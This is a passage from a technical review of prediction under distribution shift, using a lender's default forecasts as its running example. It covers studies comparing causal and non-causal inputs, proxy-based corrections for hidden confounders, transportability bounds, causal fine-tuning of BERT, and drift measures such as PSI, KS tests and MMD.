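| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | |

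Allowing for sampling error, models with all inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal inputs came second, and those with the causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

In seven tasks, models using only the causal inputs also lost significantly more accuracy between environments than models using all inputs. They lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they did so by predicting the more common outcome. Models using the arguably causal inputs and models using all inputs lost indistinguishable amounts of accuracy in 15 of the 16 tasks.

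The methods that search for stable relations didn't help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, REx and three related methods, which never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction selected any input as a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. Another causal discovery method selected causes in four of 14 tasks, but for unemployment it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

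Nastl and Hardt also removed or added single inputs, in case they had misclassified one, and tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, where some smaller sets did better in the new environment. All of them lacked the input for the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is a very clear cause of whether the pupil answers correctly.

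Five tasks included inputs that were consequences of the outcome. Models using only these inputs did no better than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. The advice-line example suggests how two weak inputs can combine. The probability of default is 20% given heavy debt and 38.6% given a call, so a yes-or-no forecast based on either one alone predicts repayment for everybody. Given both, the probability is 60%, so a model with both inputs can identify some defaulters. This explains the gain only if the inputs' relationship to the outcome stays roughly the same in the new environment.

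### What the sixteen tasks can settle

The result is clear for someone choosing between these sets of inputs for one of these tasks. It is a weaker test of whether being a cause makes an input more reliable, because the sets also differ greatly in size. A model that predicts diabetes without obesity as an input breaks the third premise. But in nine of the 16 tasks, the arguably causal set contains more than three-quarters of all the inputs, which leaves little to compare. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions rarely hold for data of this kind.

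Leaving out a needed input can increase a model's error even when the distribution doesn't shift. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, using 3,450 artificial datasets with known causal graphs. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its causes, its consequences and the other causes of those consequences. Once a model has these, every other input is redundant. Models that received only these inputs had a median error 2% to 35% lower than models that received every input, depending on the learning method. But when Wan and colleagues estimated the boundary from the data, models that used the estimate rarely beat models that received every input.

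Including a useless input does much less harm than leaving out a cause. In a simple linear model with n cases and noise variance σ², adding s useless inputs raises the squared error by about σ²s/n. For 20 useless inputs and 10,000 loans, that is 0.2% of the noise variance, and it shrinks as the number of loans grows. The error from a missing cause does not shrink, however many loans the lender collects. An analyst who is unsure whether an input matters therefore has good reason to keep it, at least if the population isn't going to change.

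Nastl and Hardt also scored the 16 tasks by counting correct yes-or-no forecasts, which is a less demanding test than checking the probabilities. A model can make the best possible yes-or-no forecasts with badly wrong probabilities, as the lender's old model did in the recession. Default rates in both groups rose sharply but stayed below 50%, so the most accurate forecast was repayment for everyone, both before and after the rise. The results therefore leave open which inputs give the best-calibrated probabilities after a shift.

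Nastl and Hardt tentatively explain why models that use all the inputs do well. They argue that if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others, and standard methods come close to finding it. This is right if the weights depend only on the inputs, which makes the change a covariate shift. If the weights can also depend on the outcome, reweighting can push a group's default rate past 50% and change the best forecast. The explanation probably doesn't cover all 16 tasks, because the WhyShift researchers found large changes in P(Y|X) between American states in similar census data.

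### Whether the tests contained the right shifts

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the 16 tasks don't meet the conditions under which causal predictors should perform better. They re-examined three tasks with large gaps in accuracy: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal had the least stable relation to the outcome. These included place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulty with seeing or remembering for insurance. Many non-causal inputs were almost perfectly stable, so it is unsurprising that models did better with them.

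Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders, but their results could arise without either. The measure considers each input separately, while the theory predicts stability only for the outcome's relation to all its causes together. In the lender's first example, debt does cause default, but the default rate among people with heavy debt would still rise if insecure jobs became more common. The outcome's mechanism may also have differed between environments. States have their own rules for public insurance, so age could affect coverage differently in each state.

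They also fault the study for not checking that each causal input had a stable relation to the outcome before including it. But using that check would mean selecting inputs for stability. The finding that such inputs generalise well would then be nearly true by definition, and wouldn't show that causal knowledge helps anyone choose them.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the outcome is

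y = ax + s b·r + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a list of non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all inputs did better. When s was −1, so that every coefficient on r changed sign, the model with only x did better.

Suppose r is independent of x and averages zero, and let V be the variance of b·r. Apart from the noise, the model with all inputs has a squared error of (1 − s)²V, and the model with x alone has s²V. The causal predictor therefore has the lower error when s is below ½. This requires the coefficients to shrink by more than half, but they needn't change sign.

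The simulation is odd evidence about causation because r is a cause of y by the usual definition. The equation generates y from r, so forcing r to a different value would change y. The simulation shows that predictions improve when the model leaves out inputs whose relation to the outcome is about to break down. It can't settle the disputed question of whether non-causes are the inputs most likely to lose that relation, because the experimenters chose what to vary.

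In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) looked for the conditions under which a benchmark can test causal models. Machlanski and colleagues take from this work the condition that spurious correlations reverse between training and test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) discuss a symptom of a poor test. On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environment are also the most accurate in the new one, and a plot of one accuracy against the other is close to a straight line. If a useful correlation had reversed, the models that relied on it most would have done best in the training environment and worst in the new one.

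Zech and colleagues' X-ray experiment had the kind of shift needed to test the argument, since the networks that did best at the original hospitals did worst in Indiana. Results from TableShift, the source of most of the 16 tasks, seem closer to the straight-line pattern. Accuracy on the original population and the change in the outcome's frequency together explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on the new population.

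This limits what the 16 tasks show about theory, but they are still relevant to practice. They compare real states, hospitals and social groups, and if reversals were common in such comparisons, several of the 16 should have contained one. But researchers chose the datasets partly because they were available, so they may not represent the changes that deployed models face. Few of the comparisons follow one population through an abrupt change such as a recession.

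The guarantee also concerns accuracy in the worst environment, which an average can hide. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) introduces a training method based on causal structure and tests it on several environments. The method was about as accurate as its competitors on average but the most accurate in the worst environment. This matches the theory's prediction, although the method's designers ran the tests themselves.

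Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may be useful for predicting deaths in hospital after the hospital changes its record system, and for predicting which pneumonia patients would die if treated at home. The rule about asthma came from the second problem. Selecting causes as inputs would not be enough to solve it, because asthma affects the risk of death, so a causal predictor could include asthma and still learn the same rule.

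### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounding. Their basic point is sound, since hidden confounding also made the lender's causal predictor fail in the recession. When a confounder is hidden, an input that carries information about it can improve the forecast even if that input isn't a cause. For instance, the lender might learn something about an applicant's employer from the number of redundancy notices in the applicant's town.

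They also claim a theorem, which is on much weaker ground. It uses mutual information, I(A;B), the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let F be the features the model extracts from its inputs, E the environment and Ŷ the prediction. The theorem covers a hidden confounder whose distribution differs between environments, where either the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. It states that

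I(Y;Ŷ) = I(F;Y|E) − I(F;Y|Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information the features give about the outcome within an environment, and the second is the part of the features' information that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a good model should learn relations specific to each environment, not a single relation that holds everywhere.

When the inputs cause the outcome, the proof relies on two inequalities:

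I(F;E|Y) ≥ I(F;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|F).

But for any three variables,

I(F;E) − I(F;E|Y) = I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|F).

The first inequality makes the left side zero or negative, and the second makes the right side zero or positive. Both inequalities can hold only if both sides are zero, and a hidden confounder gives no reason to expect that. The proof for the opposite causal direction has the same flaw, with both signs reversed.

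The lender's recession is a counterexample. With equal numbers of loans from before and after it, and with F as the missed bill, I(F;E) is 0.030 bits and I(F;E|Y) is 0.017, so the first inequality fails. A forecast that uses the missed bill fully carries 0.067 bits about default, but the theorem gives 0.054. The flaw remains in work after the preprint of May 2025. Reddy and colleagues repeat the inequalities and the theorem in their slides for ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that published the paper. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by the same group, starts from the same equation.

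The preprint's measurements of real data also include impossible values. Reddy and colleagues measure concept shift as I(Y;E|X), the information that the environment adds about the outcome once the inputs are known. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of uncertainty, so this quantity can't exceed one, but the preprint reports values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of its eight datasets. The numbers also violate the identity above. For hospital readmission, one side is −0.010 and the other is −1.964. According to their code page, the estimates come from the NPEET software library. Its main method compares distances between neighbouring data points and suits continuous measurements, so the yes-or-no outcomes may have caused these errors. The conference slides omit these figures.

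Reddy and colleagues treat these measurements as a sign that hidden confounding is common in real data. Even correct values could not have shown that, because the same distributions can also change when the outcome's mechanism and the inputs both change. The researchers also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for several datasets. For receipt of food stamps, it suggested each state's economic policies. This is plausible, but the suggestion is not evidence that these policies caused the shift.

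The accuracy figures don't depend on the theorem. Reddy and colleagues ran five learning methods on some of the 16 tasks with the same three sets of inputs. These are the average accuracies for a standard method based on decision trees (XGBoost) and for a neural network:

| Inputs | Trees, training environments | Trees, new environment | Network, training environments | Network, new environment |
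|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Both methods gain a lot from the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs makes the trees 0.3 points better in the new environment and the network 0.5 points worse. Three of the five methods did slightly better in the new environment without the remaining inputs. The case for including inputs that might be causes is therefore much stronger than the case for including every input.

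The comparison with IRM is less informative. With all inputs, IRM averaged 64.9% accuracy in the new environment, against 77.0% for the trees. But in later tuned runs on diabetes, its accuracy in the training environments averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points, while the neural network reached 87.7%. Some of those runs evidently failed to learn the task at all, so the low average may reflect the difficulty of training IRM more than any accuracy lost by looking for stable relations.

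The best support for the basic explanation comes from a simulation in which Reddy and colleagues knew the causal graph. A hidden confounder influenced the causal input, the outcome, and several other inputs that had no effect on the outcome. As the model received more of these other inputs, its error fell and P(Y|X) changed less between environments. These inputs all responded to the confounder in the same way in every environment. An input whose link to the confounder had changed could instead have increased the model's error, as missed bills would mislead the lender after a payment holiday.

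## What a model must know to adjust to a changed cause

A lender that has chosen better inputs still has to work out how far to move its forecasts when job cuts spread. Richens and Everitt proved that a decision-maker must have learned an approximate causal model of the data-generating process to keep deciding well after many different changes. The lender's problem is smaller because only one hidden cause has become more common, and a second recorded sign of job cuts may be enough to solve it.

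### A theorem about adapting to every shift

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent sees some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Before deciding, the agent learns which intervention has changed the world. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by forcing it to a fixed value. A mixture picks among such interventions at random. The agent's regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff.

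The paper has three theorems. The first states that if an agent decides optimally after every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never observes. The second states that if the agent has a small regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. The third is the converse: an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best decision after any such intervention, and one with an approximate model can find a nearly best decision.

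The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision flips. Suppose the lender gains £100 from a repaid loan and loses £300 from a default, so it should approve anyone whose risk is below 25%. An outsider describes imaginary worlds to the lender and learns only whether it would approve. In one world, everyone has missed a bill and no employer is cutting jobs, but a fraction q of borrowers default whatever happens. The risk is 10% + 90% × q, so a perfect lender stops approving when q passes one-sixth. The outsider can calculate the 10% from the value of q at which the decision flips.

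A world where every borrower faces job cuts, but some always repay, reveals the 50% in the same way. If the outsider then forces everyone to miss a bill but leaves their jobs alone, the flipping point reveals an average risk of 18%. That is a fifth of the way from 10% to 50%, so a fifth of borrowers must face job cuts. Similar questions, some with the bills hidden from the lender, fill in the rest of the table.

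A lender with a regret of up to £4 per loan might switch its decision at a risk anywhere from 24% to 26%. The outsider would then estimate the 10% figure as between 8.8% and 11.2%. Doubling the regret would roughly double the width of this range.

The theorems hold for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones where a variable never affects the expected payoff. They also require that some shift change the best decision. More restrictively, they assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment. Real loans can break this assumption, because the repayments may push a borrower into default. Richens and Everitt expect the first two theorems to extend to such cases.

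The theorems do not show that a system facing only a few shifts needs a causal model. A lender that only faced two conditions, job cuts at 20% or 60%, could store a pair of default rates for each. If someone told it which condition applied, it would decide perfectly without knowing that job cuts mattered. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. The theorems also concern the information in a system's decisions, which can determine a causal model even if the system stores nothing resembling a graph.

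*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, its choices reveal the probability that each action leads to each new state, and longer goals reveal these probabilities more precisely. But the proof assumes that the agent observes everything and that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover the lender's problem. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because they vary the world and keep the payoff fixed, while this paper varies the goals in a fixed world.

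Even with a complete causal model, the lender would have needed evidence of the size of the change to know that job cuts had spread to 60% of borrowers.

### Repair with a proxy

Suppose the lender can look up each applicant's employer in a public register of planned redundancies. The register lists the employers of 90% of borrowers who face job cuts and, because some entries are out of date, of 10% of the others. It is a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden cause. Before the recession, 26% of borrowers have a listed employer (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and afterwards 58% do. If u is the new share of borrowers facing job cuts, then

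0.58 = 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u),

which gives u = 60%. Reweighting the hidden groups, as described earlier, then changes the forecasts from 28.7% and 8.0% to the correct 43.6% and 17.6%. The lender can do this before any new borrower defaults.

The reweighting requires the default rates with and without job cuts (P(Y|X,U)) and the rate at which each group misses bills. A lender that knew these rates could do without the register, because it could also calculate that u is 60% from the rise in missed bills from 30% to 50%. The register would still help the lender check whether job cuts caused the rise. In the postal strike described earlier, missed bills rose by the same amount, but the share of listed employers would have stayed at 26%.

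Adding the register to the old model as another input would help less. The average forecast for new borrowers with a missed bill would rise from 28.7% to 38.2%, which is still too low compared with 43.6%. The old model would underestimate how likely a listed employer is to be cutting jobs, because that also depends on how common job cuts are.

The proxy must be fairly closely related to the hidden cause. With 1,000 new applicants, the 95% margin of error for u is about 4 percentage points. If the register instead listed 55% of employers that were cutting jobs and 45% of the rest, the margin would be about 31 points. The relationship between the proxy and the cause must also stay the same. If a new law doubled the number of employers that had to register, the lender would wrongly attribute some of the extra registrations to job cuts.

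### Recovering a cause that nobody recorded

The lender's old file has no record of job cuts, so the default rates in each hidden group are also unknown. A proxy can sometimes reveal them. To keep the example simple, suppose that a missed bill has no effect of its own, so that 10% of borrowers default if their jobs are safe and 50% if their employers are cutting jobs. The lender sees only these figures:

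| | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bill, employer listed | 1,420 | 646 |
| Missed bill, employer not listed | 1,580 | 214 |
| No missed bill, employer listed | 1,180 | 334 |
| No missed bill, employer not listed | 5,820 | 606 |

Subtracting half the number of loans from each number of defaults removes the borrowers facing job cuts, because exactly half of them default. The remainders, −64, −576, −256 and −2,304, come entirely from borrowers with safe jobs. Among them, missed bills and register entries are unrelated, so the ratio of listed to unlisted must be the same with or without a missed bill. It is 1 to 9 in both cases.

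Subtracting a tenth of the loans makes the borrowers with safe jobs drop out instead, and both ratios are then 9 to 1. No other fraction makes the ratios match. The lender can therefore find the two hidden default rates by looking for the fractions that do, which amounts to solving

λ² − 0.6λ + 0.05 = 0.

The solutions are 0.1 and 0.5. The remainders also give the register's listing rates, 10% and 90%, and the rates at which the two groups miss bills, 20% and 70%. The calculation doesn't show which group faces job cuts, or even that the hidden cause is job cuts, but this doesn't affect the forecasts because they average over both groups.

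Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a matrix version of this calculation, building on work by Kuroki and Pearl. They let the input affect the outcome, but only through a recorded intermediate variable, which they call a concept. They do the calculation separately for each value of the concept. If missed bills raised the risk of default only through late fees, the lender could use those fees as the concept. If missed bills also raised the risk directly, the method would fail.

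The method also requires that the proxy be related to the other variables only through the hidden cause. The input and the proxy each need at least as many categories as there are hidden states, and those states must differ in their outcome rates. If both groups of borrowers defaulted equally often, for example, the equation would have only one solution. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that analysts typically can't test the assumptions about the concept and the proxy, because they can't observe the hidden cause.

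They tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases in which one hidden state rose from 10% of the old population to 90% of the new one. The correction reduced the root-mean-square error in the probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. The simulation met the method's structural assumptions, so it shows that the calculation can work with a finite sample and a noisy proxy, but not that a real lender could find a suitable proxy.

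### Comparing past periods

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid having to reconstruct the hidden groups. One of their methods needs no concept and allows a direct effect of the input, as in the lender's original example. It requires data from several past environments instead. Suppose the lender also has loans from an earlier, milder downturn, in which 40% of borrowers faced job cuts:

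| | Original file | Earlier downturn | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a bill: employer listed | 47.3% | 66.0% | 77.2% |
| Missed a bill: defaulted | 28.7% | 38.0% | Not yet known |
| No missed bill: employer listed | 16.9% | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| No missed bill: defaulted | 8.0% | 12.0% | Not yet known |

Among borrowers who missed a bill, the default rate rose by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point in the share with a listed employer. Both figures rise linearly with the share facing job cuts, so each is also a linear function of the other. Extending the line to a listed-employer share of 77.2% gives a default rate of 43.6%. Doing the same for the other borrowers gives 17.6%. Both forecasts are correct, and the lender never had to estimate how common job cuts were.

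The general formula is

E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) P_r(w | x),

where r labels the environment, w is the value of the proxy, and m is a function that stays the same in every environment. Tsai and colleagues call m a bridge function because it connects the proxy to the outcome. For borrowers with a missed bill, m is 55% if the employer is listed and 5% if not. These are not the risks of any actual group, but their weighted average gives the right default rate in each period.

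The approach comes from proximal causal inference, which corrects estimates of causal effects for unrecorded confounders. These methods typically don't try to estimate the confounder itself, as *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) explains.

With two hidden states, the lender needs at least two past periods that differ enough and a proxy with at least two values. More hidden states require more periods and more proxy values. If the two periods had nearly the same share of job cuts, small sampling errors would tilt the line a lot. A third period would help check the line, because it should fall on it too. Tsai and colleagues show that no finite number of periods is enough in general when the hidden cause varies continuously, but they expect the error to shrink as periods are added if the relations are smooth enough.

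In three simulated tasks with three source environments each, the method achieved a higher AUC in the new environment than an ordinary model trained on all the source data. The largest gain was from 0.803 to 0.885, and the smallest was from 0.848 to 0.857. Models trained directly on the new environment reached 0.943 and 0.888 on those two tasks.

Tsai and colleagues also tested both methods on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise images in which the radiologist had found nothing wrong. They resampled the images so that the link between a patient's sex and this result changed between environments, and they used age as the proxy. The concept version, which used the radiologists' written reports as the concept, recovered much of the lost performance. But the labels came from the same reports, so a hospital with those reports could have labelled its images directly. The version that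 compared environments did no better than similar models trained without adaptation. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two source environments may have been too few, or that the two may have been too similar.

A proxy may also fail to separate some of the hidden states. The register might list firms cutting a few jobs as often as firms cutting most of them, even though the two groups' workers default at different rates. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, 2026) groups such states together and uses differences between environments to make up for the missing information. Its algorithm chooses which environments to collect data from, and it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

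All these methods need some data from the new population. If there is none, the lender can instead prepare for a range of changes. *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) describes how to use proxies to choose the linear model with the smallest worst-case error over a limited set of shifts in a hidden confounder's average.

### Putting the hidden cause in the model

A Bayesian might say that the lender's real mistake was leaving job cuts out of its model. A regime-switching model includes an unobserved state, such as normal times or recession, and the probability of moving from one state to another. Each state has its own distribution of data. The economist James Hamilton popularized such models with a 1989 model in which the American economy switched between expansion and recession. The model as a whole doesn't have to change when a recession starts, because it already includes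 recessions.

Suppose the lender thinks that each month there is a 2% chance that normal times will turn into a recession, and a 10% chance that a recession will end. In normal times 30% of applicants have missed a bill, and in a recession 50% have. The lender is certain that last month was normal. This month 10 of 20 applicants have missed a bill, which is 5.7 times as likely in a recession as in normal times. Bayes's rule raises the probability of recession from 2% to 10%. If the next two months have the same figures, the probability rises to 42% and then to 78%. The forecast for the third month's applicants with a missed bill is the average of 28.7% for normal times and 43.6% for a recession, weighted by the probability of each, or about 40%.

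A lender's model that includes recession as a possible hidden state is a good reply to the claim that probabilistic models can't cope with change. It handles gradual evidence well and expresses uncertainty about whether anything has changed. But the lender still needs a source for the default rates in each state, and if it has seen only one recession, its recession rates come from that one alone. If a postal strike caused the missed bills, the model would mistake it for a recession unless it also included strikes.

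A model's causal structure matters as much as whether it has a hidden variable. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested two neural networks with a hidden state on a harder version of their simulated data, with continuous inputs. The network whose structure matched the causal graph reached an AUC of 0.813 in the new population. The network without that structure reached 0.673, slightly below the 0.686 of an ordinary model with no hidden state. A model trained on labelled data from the new population reached 0.919. The researchers report that the networks with a hidden state were difficult to tune.

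### Bounds from partial knowledge

Transportability theory sets out when results from one population can answer a question about another. The analyst draws a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the populations. Depending on the case, the diagram and the old data either determine the answer exactly or only limit it to a range.

A lender that had recorded job cuts in its old file would know that the risk for borrowers with a missed bill lies between the 10% and 50% limits given earlier. If it also knew that job cuts now affected between 40% and 70% of borrowers, it could narrow that range to between 38.0% and 45.6%. For borrowers without a missed bill, the range would be 12.0% to 21.3%. A lender that approves anyone with a risk below 15% could then turn away the first group, but it wouldn't know whether to approve the second.

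*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) computes the worst error a given model could make in a new population. The method allows for hidden causes without listing them, because however many there are, a borrower can respond to a missed bill in only four ways: default in any case, repay in any case, default only after a missed bill, or default only without one. Each borrower also either misses a bill or doesn't, which makes eight types. A computer searches for the mixture of types that maximizes the model's error while agreeing with the old data and the diagram. In one of the paper's examples, a model with error rates of about 11% and 6% in two training populations could have an error rate of up to 18% in a third.

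An input needn't be a cause of the outcome to be safe to predict from. In another example, a model that used only the outcome's causes was wrong in 20% of cases in every population, while one that used only a consequence of the outcome was wrong in 3% to 5%, because the mechanism producing that consequence never changed. The diagram shows which inputs are safe.

The method can also train a model to have the smallest worst-case error. Jalaldoust and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the digit's colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but could match it less often, or never, in a new population. In the worst case, the error rate was about 95% with ordinary training, 65% with IRM and about 25% with their method, which is the best possible for this task. They warn that the comparison is uneven because only their method received the diagram.

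The diagram is useful only if it rules out some changes. If the lender knows that an unrecorded cause of both missed bills and default may have changed, it must mark both variables as possibly changed. Nothing then carries over from the old file, and the worst possible error is 100%.

### Causal fine-tuning of language models

A language model can also learn a link that depends on an unrecorded cause. If most Amazon reviews in the training data are positive, the model may treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of approval. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on labelled examples. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and look for features it shares with the fine-tuned model, which they assume are stable. They treat low-level features of the text as less reliable. To classify a review, they combine its stable features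 with the low-level features of 20 other reviews, one at a time, and average the results.

The averaging is meant to estimate P(y|do(x)), the probability of the outcome if someone had set the input from outside. For the lender, this is 18% with a missed bill and 12% without. After the payment holiday, the true rates were 20.9% and 11.3%, so these forecasts would have been better than the old model's 28.7% and 8.0%. In the recession, when job cuts spread, the true rate with a missed bill was 43.6%, so a forecast of 18% would have been worse than the old model's 28.7%.

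Yu and colleagues tested it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, by adding words to reviews so that they matched the label 90% of the time in training. In the new test sets the match fell to as little as 10%. These are the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores about 50:

| Added words and test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
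| Common words in Yelp reviews, 90% match | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Common words in Yelp reviews, 10% match | 49.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Name of the review site, 90% match | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Name of the review site, 10% match | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

Causal fine-tuning lost less accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, but the best scores on the hardest tests were still close to or below chance. Weight averaging, a general technique that averages the model's parameters over the course of training, did better with the common words. When the researchers made the added signal four or eight times stronger, causal fine-tuning did better than weight averaging, though by about one point or less. Its advantage disappeared when they gave it two identical copies of the fine-tuned model, as their explanation predicts. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also disappeared with enough training data. The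 tests used artificial cues in one type of text and don't show that larger models would benefit.

### Hidden states absent from the old data

Like simple reweighting, both proxy methods fail when a hidden state is new. Suppose the employers of 10% of borrowers close, as in the earlier example, and the register lists 90% of these firms. Among borrowers with a missed bill, 58% now have a listed employer. The line fitted to the two past periods predicts a default rate of 34.0% for this group, but the true rate is 41.5%. The prediction is too low because the line treats every closure as an ordinary case of job cuts. If every borrower's employer closed, the line would predict 50%, but the true rate would be 80%.

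A regime-switching model could include an extra state for events that have never happened, but its forecasts for that state would come entirely from the analyst's prior beliefs. Those beliefs may be well founded. For instance, a lender could base them on what happened to borrowers in another town after a factory closed, assuming that its own customers would behave the same way.

The lender might at least notice that something was wrong. If job cuts were the only hidden cause, the new 36% rate of missed bills would imply that the cuts affected 32% of borrowers, while the register, which now lists 32.4% of employers, would imply 28%. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gap with 10,000 new applicants, but the lender would probably overlook it with 1,000.

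## Detecting a shift from inputs and predictions alone

A lender finds out slowly whether its forecasts were right. Default usually means three missed payments within twelve months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), so loans made in the first month of a recession can't fully test the model until a year later. But applications arrive every day, so many monitors (procedures that compare data from use with a reference and raise an alarm) work without outcomes. They compare new applicants' recorded inputs, or the model's forecasts for them, with those in the old file.

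### The population stability index

The most widely used measure in lending is the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst sorts the values of an input, or the forecasts, into k groups and calculates

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of old cases in group j and Pⱼ is the share of new ones. A group whose share hasn't changed adds nothing, and any other group adds a positive amount. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

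When the recession spread job cuts, the share of applicants with a missed bill rose from 30% to 50%. The PSI is 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.30) − 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.70), or 0.17, which counts as a small change even though the default rate more than doubled. The PSI would reach 0.25 only when job cuts affected about 69% of borrowers, and by then 34% of all borrowers would be defaulting.

The customary thresholds also don't account for sampling noise. With ten equal groups and 100 new applicants, noise alone would push the PSI above 0.1 more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, it would rarely push the PSI above 0.002. Noise can also put a borderline shift on either side of a threshold. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the researchers shifted an attribute until its PSI was about 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated samples had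 a PSI below the 0.25 threshold.

Rare groups can dominate the result. A category that grows from 1 in 10,000 applicants to 3 in 100 adds 0.17, as much as the whole recession did, and a category absent from the old file makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares PSI with the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). It also derives standard errors for PSI and presents them as the first rigorous basis for a statistical test. But according to du Pisanie and colleagues, Yurdakul and Naranjo had already proposed replacing the customary thresholds with ones based on sample size and the number of groups.

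A high PSI doesn't show what has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everybody's credit file for marketing, each person gains an enquiry and the PSI rises, although nobody has become riskier. They say such changes have no real effect on the model's accuracy. That seems wrong, because the scorecard would overstate the risk for many people.

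### Many inputs at once

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits continuous inputs such as the ratio of debt to income, and needs no groups. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of old cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of cases came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a shift.

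A lender that tested 200 inputs this way would get about ten false alarms each time. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so an input raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00025. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new applicants, this increases the smallest gap that raises an alarm from 1.9 percentage points to 3.0. The correction works even if the inputs are related.

Testing each input separately can't detect a change in how the inputs are related. Suppose half of all applicants rent their homes and half have missed a bill. At first the two facts are unrelated, but later all the renters and none of the owners have missed one. Both shares are still 50%, so neither test detects the change.

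Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two old cases) + (average similarity of two new cases) − 2 × (average similarity of an old case and a new one).

If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. For the lender's single input, the similarity can be set to 1 if two applicants have the same record and 0 otherwise. Two old applicants match 58% of the time, two new ones 50%, and an old and a new one 50%. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. The analyst checks whether chance could explain this by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculating MMD² each time. The p-value is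 the share of shuffles that give a value of at least 0.08. The test requires a lot of computation, since 20,000 applicants make about 200 million pairs.

### Classifiers and model outputs

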